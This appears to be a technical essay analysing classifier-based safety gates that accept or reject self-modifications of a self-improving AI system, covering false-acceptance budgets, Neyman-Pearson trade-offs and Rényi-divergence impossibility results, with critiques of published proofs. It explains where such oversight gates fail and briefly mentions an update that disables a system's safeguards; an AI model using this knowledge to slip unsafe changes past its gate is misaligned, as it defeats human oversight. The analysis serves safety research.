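# How Fast the Error of a Classifier Safety Gate Falls as Its Training Data Grows

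## The gate, its two errors and the risk budget

A self-improving AI system proposes changes to its own parameters or code, keeps some of them, and then proposes further changes to the resulting system. A kept change may make the system more capable, but it may also make it unsafe. A safety gate is a rule that accepts or rejects each proposed change before it takes effect. One way to build a gate with few resources is to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples labelled safe or unsafe to predict the label of a new change. Classifiers make some errors, and these add up over a long run, so a gate that looks quite accurate on any single change can still eventually accept an unsafe one.

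More labelled examples usually make a classifier more accurate. The number needed to reduce the error fast enough depends on which error we mean and how much of it is acceptable over the whole run. Here, t is the step number in the run and m is the number of labelled examples.

### The loop

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, divide the loop among a solver that carries out tasks, a proposer that suggests updates, and a gate that decides on them. Scrivens (March 2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, adds an oracle, a slow, compute-intensive procedure, such as exhaustive simulation, that gives the true safety label of a proposed change. For each proposed change, or mutation, the gate computes a short list of numbers, called features, from the mutated parameters, and a classifier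 uses them to accept or reject the mutation. If the mutation is accepted, the mutated system replaces the current one and makes the next proposal; otherwise the current system stays and proposes another. The gate uses a classifier because the oracle is too slow to consult at every step, so the oracle mainly labels training examples.

A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), runs this loop on a small 240-parameter neural network that steers a simulated robot past three circular obstacles. A mutation adds a little random noise to every parameter, and the result counts as unsafe if the robot's centre enters an obstacle. About 19% of the mutations of a safe controller are still safe. The oracle simulates 15 trajectories of 200 steps each and takes 410 milliseconds per mutation, compared with 0.01 milliseconds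 for a gate that only measures how far the parameters have moved. Some of the classifiers take 13 hand-designed features as input, and others take all 240 raw parameters.

The idea of gating self-modification is older than learned gates. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after finding a formal proof that the rewrite yields higher utility than keeping the current code. The machine must therefore ignore every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, a limit Schmidhuber attributed to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives a related result that, for sufficiently expressive agents, no program that always halts with an answer can accept all strict improvements and nothing else. Statistical gates accept evidence weaker than proof.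 Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept a change based on trials of that change and limit the chance that the system ever adopts one that is not an improvement. They cite work by Feng and colleagues (2021) on updates to medical prediction models as a forerunner. A trained classifier relaxes the requirement further, because it predicts safety from features without trying the change.

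### Two error rates

A gate can go wrong by accepting an unsafe mutation or by rejecting a safe one. Two conditional probabilities describe how often it does so at step t:

δₜ = P(gate accepts | mutation is unsafe), the false acceptance rate

TPRₜ = P(gate accepts | mutation is safe), the true positive rate

The false rejection rate is 1 − TPRₜ. Neither this rate nor the false acceptance rate means much alone. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out, for gates on software agents, that a gate which rejects everything has no false acceptances but is worthless.

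Most of learning theory concerns a different quantity, the overall misclassification risk, which is the probability that the classifier gets a randomly drawn case wrong. Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, write it as a weighted mix of the two error rates:

R = P(unsafe) · δ + P(safe) · (1 − TPR)

R weights the two errors by how common unsafe and safe proposals are, so a gate can have a low R while rejecting almost every safe proposal. One of the robot gates, which Scrivens trained once on 200 labelled examples, had on average δ = 0.37 and TPR = 0.42. With 81% of proposals unsafe, its R is about 0.41. Another gate, retrained every 50 steps, rejected every proposal after step 42 and averaged δ = 0.02 and TPR = 0.01. Its R is about 0.2, half that of the first gate.

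Accuracy misleads in the opposite direction when unsafe mutations are rare. Suppose a gate uses a single feature with three values. The feature is high for 60% of safe mutations, medium for 30% and low for 10%; for unsafe mutations, it is high for 10%, medium for 30% and low for 60%. If only one proposed mutation in ten is unsafe, safe mutations outnumber unsafe ones by three to two even when the feature is low, so the rule with the fewest mistakes accepts everything. That rule is right 90% of the time but has a false acceptance rate of 1.

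A bound on R implies a bound on δ, since δ can be at most R / P(unsafe). An overall error of 1% would limit the robot's false acceptance rate to about 1.2%. Where only one proposal in a thousand is unsafe, a gate could accept every unsafe proposal and still have an overall error below 1%.

### What more data can lower

Suppose that half of all proposals are unsafe, and keep the three-valued feature. The best possible rule accepts high readings, rejects low ones and can do either with medium ones. It errs on 25% of proposals. A billion labelled examples would not lower this rate, because a tenth of unsafe mutations would still read high. This floor is called the irreducible error, or Bayes error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) defines it as the lowest expected error that any function of the features can achieve. It is above zero whenever safe and unsafe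 mutations overlap, meaning that they can look the same in the features the gate reads.

Whatever a trained classifier adds on top is its excess error:

error of the trained gate = irreducible error + excess error

Only the excess error falls as m grows, and in general not all of it. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024) splits it into an estimation error and an approximation error. Estimation error arises because training on a finite sample selects a somewhat wrong member of the chosen family of classifiers. Approximation error arises because even the best member of that family may be worse than the best possible rule. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), more data can reduce the estimation error, but reducing the approximation error requires a richer family, which makes estimation harder. With enough examples, a gate limited to straight-line boundaries in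 its feature space will settle on the best straight line, and further examples will not improve it. For this reason many results, including those of Rigollet and Tong, measure excess error against the best classifier in a stated family and leave out the approximation error.

The irreducible error is a floor under R, but the false acceptance rate δ has no floor of its own, since a stricter gate can push it as low as one likes by rejecting more safe mutations. However, *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) states that, for self-improving agents, the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate is at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the distributions of evidence for safe and unsafe mutations. This distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to the same observable event. With the three-valued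 feature it is 0.5 (unsafe mutations read low 60% of the time and safe ones 10%), so the two error rates add up to at least 0.5 however much data the gate has learned from.

### The trade-off curve

For each permitted false acceptance rate there is a highest true positive rate that any rule on the given features can reach. Plotted against each other, these values form the trade-off curve. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, identifies the rules that lie on it. Let p⁺(x) be the probability (or probability density) of the features x among safe mutations and p⁻(x) the same among unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is

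L(x) = p⁺(x) / p⁻(x)

The best rule accepts when L(x) is above a threshold k, rejects when it is below k, and, when it equals k, accepts with the probability that brings the false acceptance rate to the permitted level.

In the three-valued example, the likelihood ratio is 6 for high, 1 for medium and 1/6 for low. If the permitted δ is 0.1, the best gate accepts all high readings and no others, for a TPR of 0.6. At δ = 0.05 it accepts each high reading with probability 1/2, and TPR drops to 0.3. At δ = 0.25 it accepts all the high readings and half the medium ones, for a TPR of 0.75. The best gate accepts readings with the highest likelihood ratio first because they add the most true acceptance per unit of false acceptance.

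The proof is short. Let a(x) be the probability that the likelihood-ratio rule accepts a mutation with features x, and b(x) the probability that some rival rule does. Where p⁺(x) is larger than k · p⁻(x), the likelihood-ratio rule always accepts, so a(x) is at least b(x). Where p⁺(x) is smaller, it always rejects, so a(x) is at most b(x). Hence the product (a(x) − b(x)) · (p⁺(x) − k · p⁻(x)) is never negative, and summing it over all x gives

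TPR(a) − TPR(b) ≥ k · (δ(a) − δ(b))

If the rival accepts no more unsafe mutations than the likelihood-ratio rule, the right-hand side is zero or more, so the rival cannot have the higher TPR.

*When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (2026) works with trade-off functions, which give the false rejection rate of the best rule at each δ and are convex, continuous and non-increasing. They are convex because a gate can be randomized. A gate that tosses a fair coin to choose between two other gates has error rates halfway between theirs, so the best achievable curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points.

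Rigollet and Tong stress that a learner cannot compute this ideal rule, because the rule requires the two distributions and the learner has only samples from them. A trained gate will rank some feature values wrongly, which leaves it on the wrong side of the curve. It will also place its threshold a little off. That error alone only moves the gate along the curve, but it may push the false acceptance rate above the permitted one. Labelled examples reduce both faults, but moving the curve itself requires different features.

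### Budgeting risk over a run

Let uₜ be the probability that the proposal at step t is unsafe. The gate then accepts an unsafe mutation at step t with probability uₜ · δₜ, which is at most δₜ. Over T steps, the expected number of unsafe acceptances is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T, and the chance of at least one cannot exceed that expected number. This holds even if the steps are not independent. One can therefore keep the chance of ever accepting an unsafe mutation at or below 5% by planning a sequence of false acceptance rates, called a risk schedule, that sums to 0.05.

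If the run has no fixed end, the schedule must be summable, meaning that its infinite sum is finite. No constant rate above zero is summable, however small. A rate of one in a thousand adds up to 1 after a thousand steps and to 1,000 after a million. Rates that fall like 1/t are not summable either, but their sum, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, grows slowly, roughly like the natural logarithm of T. A schedule of 0.01/t passes a total of 0.05 at step 83 and reaches only about 0.14 after a million steps, so its lack of a finite sum matters less in a short run than in one with no fixed end.

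Slightly faster decay is enough. The sum of 1/t² is π²/6, about 1.64. The terms of 1/(t(t+1)) can each be written as 1/t − 1/(t+1), so that neighbouring terms cancel and the sum is exactly 1. Close to the borderline lies 1/(t ln² t), which has to start at t = 2 because ln 1 is zero. The area under its curve from 2 onwards is 1/ln 2, which is finite, and the sum comes to about 2.11. Scaled so that each totals 0.05, the three schedules permit the following false acceptance rates:

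| Schedule | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 1,000 | Step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05/(t(t+1)) | 0.025 | 0.00045 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.0304/t² | 0.030 | 0.00030 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.0237/(t ln² t) | none | 0.00045 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The schedule 0.05/(t(t+1)), a form that Wu and colleagues also use, allocates half its budget to the first step. By step 1,000 it allows the gate to accept one unsafe mutation in twenty million. The logarithmic schedule has the same total budget but allows ten times as much at step 1,000 and some 2,500 times as much at step one million. If the length of the run is known in advance, neither schedule is necessary, and the budget can be divided equally, which gives 0.00005 per step over 1,000 steps. Wu and colleagues suggest this uniform split as the reference for fixed horizons.

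The classifiers in the robot experiment were far from such figures. Scrivens reports that the false acceptance rates of the gate trained once add up to 183.6 over 500 steps. The retrained gate's rates add up to 13.5, and that total stopped growing only because the gate had begun to reject everything. Five hundred steps cannot show whether the infinite sum is finite, but 183.6 is already thousands of times a budget of 0.05.

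Statisticians faced this problem earlier, in long sequences of hypothesis tests where even one false discovery would do serious harm. As *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) describes it, Foster and Stine's 2008 alpha-spending method divides a total error budget among the tests in this way, and its guarantee holds however the tests depend on one another. Gao and colleagues instead limit the expected proportion of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse than what they replace, arguing that controlling the chance of any false acceptance makes gates so conservative that they reject useful updates. Whether limiting the proportion is enough presumably depends on how much harm a single bad update can do. It may well be enough if a bad update only lowers a benchmark score, but it is hard to see how it could be if the update disables the system's safeguards.

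### The dual conditions

Scrivens asks for two things from a gate on an endless run:

Σ δₜ < ∞ (bounded cumulative risk)

Σ TPRₜ = ∞ (unbounded cumulative utility)

The condition on δₜ requires the risk schedule to be summable. The condition on TPRₜ excludes a gate that meets its risk budget by rejecting everything. If the true positive rates had a finite sum, the expected number of safe mutations accepted over the whole run would be finite, and the system would almost surely stop changing eventually. Scrivens defends the infinite sum as the weakest requirement that rules this out, since any finite target would be arbitrary.

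This condition is weak. A true positive rate of 1/t satisfies it, yet a gate with that rate accepts only about 14 safe mutations in the first million steps, even if every proposal is safe. The condition also counts safe mutations whether or not they are useful. It implies endless acceptances only if safe proposals do not become ever rarer.

The condition on risk gives a positive probability of never accepting an unsafe mutation, as Scrivens states in the paper's introduction. Elsewhere in the paper, Scrivens writes that the condition makes the system "almost surely safe over infinitely many steps", which is too strong, because "almost surely" in probability theory means with probability 1. If each δₜ is below 1 and holds whatever happened at earlier steps, the chance of never accepting an unsafe mutation is at least the infinite product (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)(1 − δ₃)…, which is above zero exactly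 when the rates have a finite sum. The product can still be far from 1. With δₜ = 1/(t+1)², the sum is about 0.64 and the product is exactly one half, so if every proposal were unsafe and the gate's errors were independent, the system would have a 50% chance of staying safe. The condition does guarantee with probability 1 that the number of unsafe acceptances is finite, but for many systems one would be too many. To make safety likely, the total has to be small as well as finite, which is the reason for a budget like 0.05.

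Each condition is modest on its own, but the two conflict because a gate on the trade-off curve can lower δₜ only by also lowering TPRₜ. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) gave an earlier result of this kind for hypothesis testing. It showed that, in a standard Gaussian model, alpha-spending with power-law levels makes only a finite expected number of discoveries, however long the sequence of tests. For a safety gate, suppose the feature values of safe and unsafe mutations follow two bell curves of equal width, with means one standard deviation apart. Under the schedule δₜ = 0.05/(t(t+1)), the best possible gate on those features accepts 17% of safe mutations at step 1, about 1% at step 10, and fewer than one in 100,000 at step 1,000. Scrivens proves that no classifier can satisfy both conditions when the schedule falls like a power of t and the overlap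 between the two distributions meets certain assumptions.

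## Finding the error that more data cannot remove

Scrivens's impossibility proof does not depend on the number of labelled examples, so it applies even to a gate that has learned everything its features can reveal. It does assume that unsafe mutations occur wherever safe ones do, and that very strong evidence of safety is rare. Whether mutations meet these assumptions depends partly on which features the designer gives the gate.

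### When no reading guarantees safety

Let P⁺ and P⁻ be the distributions of the features among safe and unsafe mutations. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) defines P⁺ as absolutely continuous with respect to P⁻ if every set of feature values that has probability zero under P⁻ also has probability zero under P⁺. Then no feature values guarantee that a mutation is safe. At the opposite extreme, the two distributions are mutually singular if some set of feature values contains all the safe mutations and none of the unsafe ones, apart from cases of probability zero. A perfect gate then exists, although it's possible that nobody knows how to find it.

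The theorem requires absolute continuity, which is a stronger condition than some safe and unsafe mutations looking alike. Suppose one safe mutation in ten shows a reading that no unsafe mutation shows, while the rest are thoroughly mixed with unsafe ones. A gate that accepts only that reading has δ = 0 and TPR = 0.1 at every step, which meets both dual conditions. Readings that only unsafe mutations show do not affect the theorem.

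D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, study the same issue in medicine and social science, where the two groups are people who did and did not receive a treatment. In their terms, let e(x) be the probability that a mutation with features x is safe. Absolute continuity requires e(x) to stay below 1. A stronger condition, strict overlap, keeps e(x) between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. By Bayes' theorem, strict overlap limits the likelihood ratio L(x) in both directions, and the upper limit is

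L(x) ≤ K, where K = (1 − η)/η · P(unsafe)/P(safe)

If L never exceeds K, each reading that the gate accepts adds at most K times as much to TPR as to δ, so TPR ≤ K · δ. In the robot experiment, K would be about 38 if no reading could raise the probability of safety above 90%. With a total risk budget of 0.05, the true positive rates over an endless run would add up to less than 2. Since only 19% of proposals are safe, the gate would accept fewer than 0.4 safe mutations on average over the whole run. Under any summable schedule, the true positive rates would have a finite sum, because it could be at most 38 times the sum of δₜ.

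Strict overlap is a restrictive assumption, though. D'Amour and colleagues point out that two different bell curves never satisfy it, because their likelihood ratio grows without limit in one or both tails. A more useful theory has to allow very high likelihood ratios as long as they are rare.

### Measuring how strong the evidence can be

The Rényi divergence does this. For an order α above 1, it is

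D_α = 1/(α − 1) · ln E⁻[L^α]

where E⁻ stands for the average over unsafe mutations. Under absolute continuity, L itself averages exactly 1 over unsafe mutations, so the average of L^α exceeds 1 only if L varies. A higher order gives more weight to rare readings with very high L, and the divergence therefore never falls as α rises.

For the three-valued feature from earlier, whose likelihood ratios are 6, 1 and 1/6, the average of L² is about 3.92, so the divergence of order 2 is ln 3.92, or about 1.37. As the order α grows, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, which is ln 6, or about 1.79. For bell curves of equal width whose means lie Δ standard deviations apart, the divergence of order α is αΔ²/2. This is finite at every order but grows without limit as α grows, because the likelihood ratio has no upper limit in the tail.

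Two distributions can overlap and still have an infinite divergence. Van Erven and Harremoës give the example of a distribution with density e^(−2|x|) compared with a standard bell curve. Both can produce any real number, so no single value shows for certain which distribution it came from. Yet the first has so much more probability far from zero that the divergence is infinite at every order above 1. Scrivens lists an infinite divergence as equivalent to perfect separation, but in this example the divergence is infinite and the distributions are not perfectly separated.

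### The proof of Theorem 1

Let A be the set of feature values that the gate accepts at step t. Its two rates are

δₜ = ∫_A p⁻(x) dx

TPRₜ = ∫_A p⁺(x) dx = ∫_A L(x) p⁻(x) dx

The last step uses absolute continuity. If some safe mutations had readings that unsafe ones never have, p⁻ would be zero at those readings and the final integral would leave those mutations out.

Next comes Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product. For non-negative f and g,

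E⁻[f · g] ≤ (E⁻[f^α])^(1/α) · (E⁻[g^α′])^(1/α′), with α′ = α/(α − 1)

Take f to be L, and let g equal 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. The left-hand side is then TPRₜ. Raising g to a power changes nothing, so its average is δₜ, and 1/α′ equals (α − 1)/α. Calling this exponent β gives

TPRₜ ≤ C · δₜ^β, with β = (α − 1)/α and C = exp(β · D_α)

The constant C is the first factor, (E⁻[L^α])^(1/α), rewritten in terms of the divergence. Because β is below 1, the cap on TPR falls more slowly than δ. With α = 2, for instance, β is 1/2, so reducing δ a hundredfold lowers the cap only tenfold.

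For a schedule δₜ ≤ c/t^p with p above 1, adding up the caps gives

Σ TPRₜ ≤ C · c^β · Σ 1/t^(pβ)

The sum on the right is finite exactly when pβ is above 1, that is, when α is above p/(p − 1). Theorem 1 therefore assumes that the divergence is finite at some order above p/(p − 1). Under this assumption, the true positive rates have a finite sum, so the gate fails the utility condition. The argument needs this power-law form and does not apply to some summable schedules that fall more slowly.

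The inequality for a single step is older than the theorem. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, calls it "probability preservation" and credits it to cryptography work by Langlois and colleagues. Scrivens describes it as standard and presents summing it over steps as the new part.

It has a second derivation, which *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) mentions in restating the bound. Processing data cannot increase the Rényi divergence, and a gate's decision is a way of processing the features. The divergence between the decisions on safe and unsafe mutations is therefore at most D_α:

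TPR^α · δ^(1−α) + (1 − TPR)^α · (1 − δ)^(1−α) ≤ exp((α − 1) · D_α)

Dropping the second term on the left gives the bound from Hölder's inequality. *Minimax Quantile Bounds via Information Measures* (2026) notes, in a related setting, that keeping both terms gives a sharper result that is harder to compute. With the three-valued feature, α = 2 and δ = 0.1, the upper bound on TPR is 0.626 from Hölder's inequality and 0.612 with both terms, while the best gate reaches 0.6.

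### How much the condition on the order matters

A schedule of c/t² requires a finite divergence at some order above 2. A schedule of c/t^1.5 requires an order above 3, and c/t^1.1 requires one above 11. The more slowly the schedule falls, the rarer very strong evidence of safety has to be. Bell curves of equal width satisfy the condition for every schedule c/t^p with p above 1.

Theorem 1 may not apply when the two groups' bell curves differ in width. Suppose the features of both groups follow bell curves with the same mean, but the variance among safe mutations is v times that among unsafe ones, with v above 1. Van Erven and Harremoës's formula for normal distributions gives a finite divergence only at orders below v/(v − 1). Theorem 1 needs a finite divergence at order p/(p − 1), so it applies only when v is less than p.

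When v is larger, the theorem's conclusion can be false. With v = 3 and δₜ = 0.1/t², for example, the best gate accepts readings far from the mean on either side, where safe mutations outnumber unsafe ones. Its true positive rate falls roughly as the cube root of δₜ, or as t^(−2/3), so the sum of these rates is infinite. At step 1,000 the gate still accepts about one safe mutation in 500, with a false acceptance rate of one in ten million. It meets both dual conditions even though no reading guarantees safety.

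I would guess that safe mutations are usually the less spread-out group, since larger changes are more likely to break something.

 That depends on the features, however, so a designer who relies on the theorem has to check it.

### A second proof, by counting

Scrivens reaches the same conclusion in Theorem 4 without Hölder's inequality. The best gate's threshold on the likelihood ratio rises as the permitted δₜ falls, so a mutation with given features would pass the gate at early steps and fail at all later ones.

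To count the steps at which it would pass, let u be the fraction of unsafe mutations with a higher likelihood ratio. Any gate that accepts this mutation also accepts all of those, so u can be at most δₜ. With δₜ = c/t^p, this holds for at most (c/u)^(1/p) steps. Adding up the true positive rates over all steps is the same as averaging this count over safe mutations, because the order of summation does not matter when every term is non-negative. Hence

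Σ TPRₜ ≤ c^(1/p) · E⁺[u^(−1/p)]

where E⁺ is the average over safe mutations.

For equal bell curves with Δ = 1 and p = 2, Scrivens reports a bound of 1.76 from counting, 13% lower than the 2.03 from Hölder's inequality. These figures match a schedule of 0.1/t², for which the best gate's true positive rates actually add up to about 1.2. So even if every proposal were safe, the best gate on these features would accept only one or two, on average, in an endless run.

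The paper presents the two proofs as independent and states Theorem 4 for any pair of distributions whose divergence is finite at some order above 1. That assumption is too weak. The bell curves with v = 3 satisfy it, since their divergence is finite at orders below 1.5, yet with p = 2 their true positive rates have an infinite sum. The average of u^(−1/p) is finite only if very small values of u are rare enough among safe mutations, which is nearly what Theorem 1 requires. Counting therefore gives a better constant but hardly extends the result to new cases.

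### The mutual-information bound

Proposition 1 in the same paper uses mutual information, which measures how much the gate's decision reduces uncertainty about whether the mutation is safe. Let Iₜ be this quantity at step t. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two distributions can be when their divergence is small, leads to TPRₜ ≤ δₜ + √(2Iₜ). If the Iₜ add up to at most I₀ over N steps, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

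Σ TPRₜ ≤ Σ δₜ + √(2 · N · I₀)

The right-hand side grows as the square root of the number of steps, so, as Scrivens acknowledges, the bound cannot show that the sum on the left is finite. The bound is also loose. For a million steps, a total risk of 1 and Δ = 1, it gives 7,463, while the exact ceiling is 87.

A larger difficulty is that the information budget I₀ is assumed. A gate that kept a true positive rate of 0.5 while δₜ fell towards zero would gain roughly the same information at every step, so its total would grow in proportion to N. Assuming a fixed I₀ for an endless run rules out such a gate from the start.

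The constant also needs a correction, which does not affect the square-root growth. The factor 2 is right when half of all proposals are safe, but in general it should be 1/(2 · P(safe) · P(unsafe)). If only 1% of proposals are safe, a perfect gate has a mutual information of about 0.056 and a true positive rate of 1, but the published formula would cap that rate at 0.33. For the robot, with 19% safe, the factor should be about 3.2.

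### Whether the exponent can be improved

A bound with a larger exponent than β would force TPR down faster. Scrivens's Theorem 3 states that no larger exponent holds for all pairs of distributions with a given limit on D_α. The paper's evidence is a pair of equal bell curves with separation Δ, for which it sets the order α to 1 + 2/Δ². When Δ = 1, α = 3 and β = 2/3.

The theorem's claim is correct, but the example does not prove it. For bell curves of equal width, the best gate's TPR falls almost as fast as δ. The paper's appendix shows that the ratio ln TPR / ln δ tends to 1 as δ approaches zero, so such curves satisfy a bound with any exponent below 1, including many above 2/3. At δ = 10⁻⁶ and Δ = 1, the bound of order α = 3 caps TPR at 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. Order 5.3, with an exponent of 0.81, gives a tighter cap of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and the true value is 0.9 × 10⁻⁴. Mironov had noted that the best order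 varies in this way, because raising α increases both the divergence and the exponent.

A likelihood ratio with only two levels does prove the claim. Let a feature have a rare value and a common one. Unsafe mutations show the rare value with probability δ, and safe mutations show it with probability κ · δ^β, where κ is a constant. The rare value contributes

δ · (κ · δ^β / δ)^α = κ^α

to the average of L^α, however small δ is, because αβ = α − 1. The common value contributes less than 1, provided that the rare value is at least as likely among safe mutations. The whole average therefore stays below κ^α + 1, and choosing κ to suit keeps D_α under any given limit above zero. A gate that accepts only the rare value has a false acceptance rate of δ and a TPR of κ · δ^β. For small enough δ, this exceeds any bound of the form C′ · δ^γ with γ above β.

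With α = 2 and κ = 1, for example, one unsafe mutation in a million and one safe mutation in a thousand might show the rare value. The average of L² is then just under 2, and Hölder's inequality caps TPR at 0.0014, while the actual TPR is 0.001. *On Pairs of f-divergences and their Joint Range* (2010) helps explain why two values are enough. It proves that, for a broad class of divergences, two-point distributions essentially determine which pairs of divergence values can occur together.

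The distributions in this construction change with δ, whereas Theorem 1 keeps one pair for the whole run. The bell curves of unequal width provide an example with a fixed pair. Their TPR falls roughly as δ^(1/v), so no fixed exponent above 1/v can hold for them, while Hölder's inequality gives every exponent below 1/v.

### Features create the overlap

Scrivens labels the robot's mutations with a deterministic oracle that runs each controller from fixed starting points with fixed random seeds, so the same 240 parameters always receive the same label. The safe and unsafe mutations therefore occupy disjoint sets in the full parameter space, which makes P⁺ and P⁻ mutually singular. Their divergence is infinite, the irreducible error is zero, and Theorem 1 does not apply.

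Overlap can arise only when the gate reads less than the full parameters. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) measures the irreducible error a feature map adds by subtracting the irreducible error on the original inputs from that on the transformed features. For the robot, the irreducible error on the original inputs is zero, so all of the irreducible error comes from the feature map. A feature map can also reduce the divergence from infinity to a finite number, but by the data-processing inequality it can never increase it.

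The 13 hand-designed features discard much of the information in the network's parameters. They are the overall sizes of three weight matrices and the bias vector, one number for the strength of the recurrent connections, and the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of both the time constants and all the parameters. Swapping the two rows of the output matrix exchanges the robot's horizontal and vertical forces but leaves all 13 numbers unchanged. The features also lose information about small mutations, because random noise can move the parameters in 240 independent directions and, to a first approximation, the features capture at most 13 of them. Overlap is therefore very plausible for gates that use these features.

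The theorem cannot explain failures in gates that read all 240 parameters. Several such classifiers failed in Scrivens's experiments, but their errors must have come from too few examples or an unsuitable family of classifiers. Both are forms of excess error, though reducing them might take an impractical number of examples.

Scrivens argues that overlap is nonetheless unavoidable, partly because if the two groups were perfectly separable, a rule without errors would exist and no gate would be necessary. But the oracle is already such a rule, and the gate exists only because the oracle is slow. Perfect separability would not guarantee a faster rule, so a gate could still be necessary.

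The other argument is geometric and uses transversality, the idea that two smooth surfaces in general position cross cleanly where they meet. The parameter settings that share a given feature value form a surface. If the boundary between safe and unsafe settings cuts through that surface, some settings with identical features are safe and others are not. Scrivens concludes that every neighbourhood in feature space contains both kinds. This is reasonable for coarse summaries such as the 13 features, but transversality does not guarantee that the surfaces meet. If the features are the full parameters, each surface is a single point, and a point well inside the safe region has only safe neighbours.

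Even a single feature can break the pattern. One such feature is the distance between the mutated parameters and those of a controller known to be safe with some margin. If behaviour changes smoothly enough with the parameters, every mutation within a certain distance is safe, so absolute continuity fails. Scrivens's verification gate relies on this feature. How much the feature helps depends on how many proposals fall within that distance, and almost none do at the mutation size used in the classifier experiments.

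The geometric argument also doesn't establish the orders α for which the divergence D_α is finite. Scrivens states that, with Gaussian mutations and a piecewise smooth boundary, D_α is finite for orders near 1, but Theorem 1 requires an order above 2 for a schedule of c/t². If the divergence were finite only up to order 1.1, the theorem would cover only schedules that fall faster than 1/t¹¹.

### What measurements can reveal

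As empirical evidence that safe and unsafe mutations overlap, Scrivens reports separations between them of 0.091 for a simulated two-jointed arm, 0.059 for a swimmer and 0.062 for a running cheetah. With separations this small, the features would be nearly useless for telling safe mutations from unsafe ones if they followed bell curves of equal width. Even at the largest separation, Δ = 0.091, a gate that accepts 1% of unsafe mutations could then accept at most 1.27% of safe ones.

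However, the measurement is only the distance between the two means divided by the standard deviation, and two distributions can have the same mean without overlapping. If every safe mutation had a reading between −1 and 1, and unsafe mutations fell evenly on either side of that range, the measured separation would be zero, but a perfect gate would be easy to write. The three simulated bodies also had deterministic oracles, so no point in the full parameter space was both safe and unsafe, whatever the distance between the means.

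Classification accuracy on fresh examples is more informative, but it can only provide evidence against overlap. D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap no classifier's accuracy can exceed 1 − η. If a gate is right on 95% of new proposals, η can therefore be at most 0.05, apart from sampling error. Low accuracy does not establish overlap, because the classifier may be poor. Perfect accuracy on the training examples does not rule out overlap, because a flexible network can memorise them.

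Adding features also makes strict overlap harder to maintain. D'Amour and colleagues show that strict overlap limits the total information separating the two groups, however many features there are. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe mutations and η = 0.1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the Rényi divergence in the limit of order 1, can be at most 1.76. Each feature can therefore add at most 0.135 on average if there are 13 features, and only 0.007 if there are 240. If a designer keeps adding informative features, strict overlap will eventually fail, although the gate will have more inputs to learn from.

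The theorem depends most on readings that are rare among unsafe mutations, and their probabilities are the hardest to measure. If a reading appears in none of 3,000 unsafe examples, its probability among unsafe mutations could still be as high as one in a thousand. In the two-level example, the rare value accounts for half of the average of L², but a sample of 1,000 unsafe mutations has a 99.9% chance of missing it. An estimate of the divergence from such a sample would almost always be far too low, and would not show that a much better gate was possible.

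## Checking whether the impossibility result covers a given case

Theorem 1 covers risk schedules that fall like a power of t, and only when the divergence is finite at a high enough order. A designer can't use it to determine whether some other summable schedule would let the gate keep accepting safe mutations forever, which depends on whether the likelihood ratio L has an upper bound.

### The dividing line

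If L never exceeds some number M, then TPRₜ ≤ M · δₜ at every step, as under strict overlap. Any finite total risk therefore limits total usefulness to M times that risk, whatever the schedule. The three-valued feature has M = 6, so with a total risk of 0.05, the true positive rates over an endless run add up to at most 0.3. The limit still holds if the distributions change from step to step, as long as the same M holds throughout.

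Now suppose L has no upper limit: however high the level, a few mutations show readings above it. A schedule that meets both dual conditions then exists, and one can build it in blocks of steps with risk budgets of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In block j, the gate considers only readings with L of at least 2^j. Let q be the fraction of unsafe mutations that show such readings. If q is zero, a gate that accepts these readings has δ = 0 and a positive TPR, and nothing more is necessary. Otherwise, let the block last n steps, with n at least 2^(−j)/q, and let the gate accept each such reading with probability 2^(−j)/(n · q). At every step of the block,

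δ = 2^(−j)/n

TPR ≥ 2^j · δ = 1/n

Over the n steps of block j, the false acceptance rates add up to 2^(−j) and the true positive rates to at least 1. The total risk over the whole run is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, while each block adds at least one expected acceptance if all proposals are safe. Multiplying all the gate's acceptance probabilities by 0.05 reduces the total risk to 0.05. Each block then adds at least 0.05 expected acceptances, so their sum over all blocks is still infinite.

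Bounded risk therefore implies bounded usefulness under every summable schedule if and only if L is bounded. If L is unbounded, some summable schedules allow unbounded usefulness but others may not, so the designer has to work out the sum of the true positive rates for the specific schedule.

The blocks can become very long. For equal bell curves with Δ = 1, the first block needs 5 steps, the fifth about 850 and the tenth about 18 billion.

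Whether the impossibility result applies depends on the tail of the likelihood ratio L, which is easy to confuse with the tails of the features. For two Laplace distributions with equal width and means one standard deviation apart, L never exceeds e^√2, or about 4.1. For two bell curves with equal width and the same separation, L is unbounded, even though bell curves have thinner tails.

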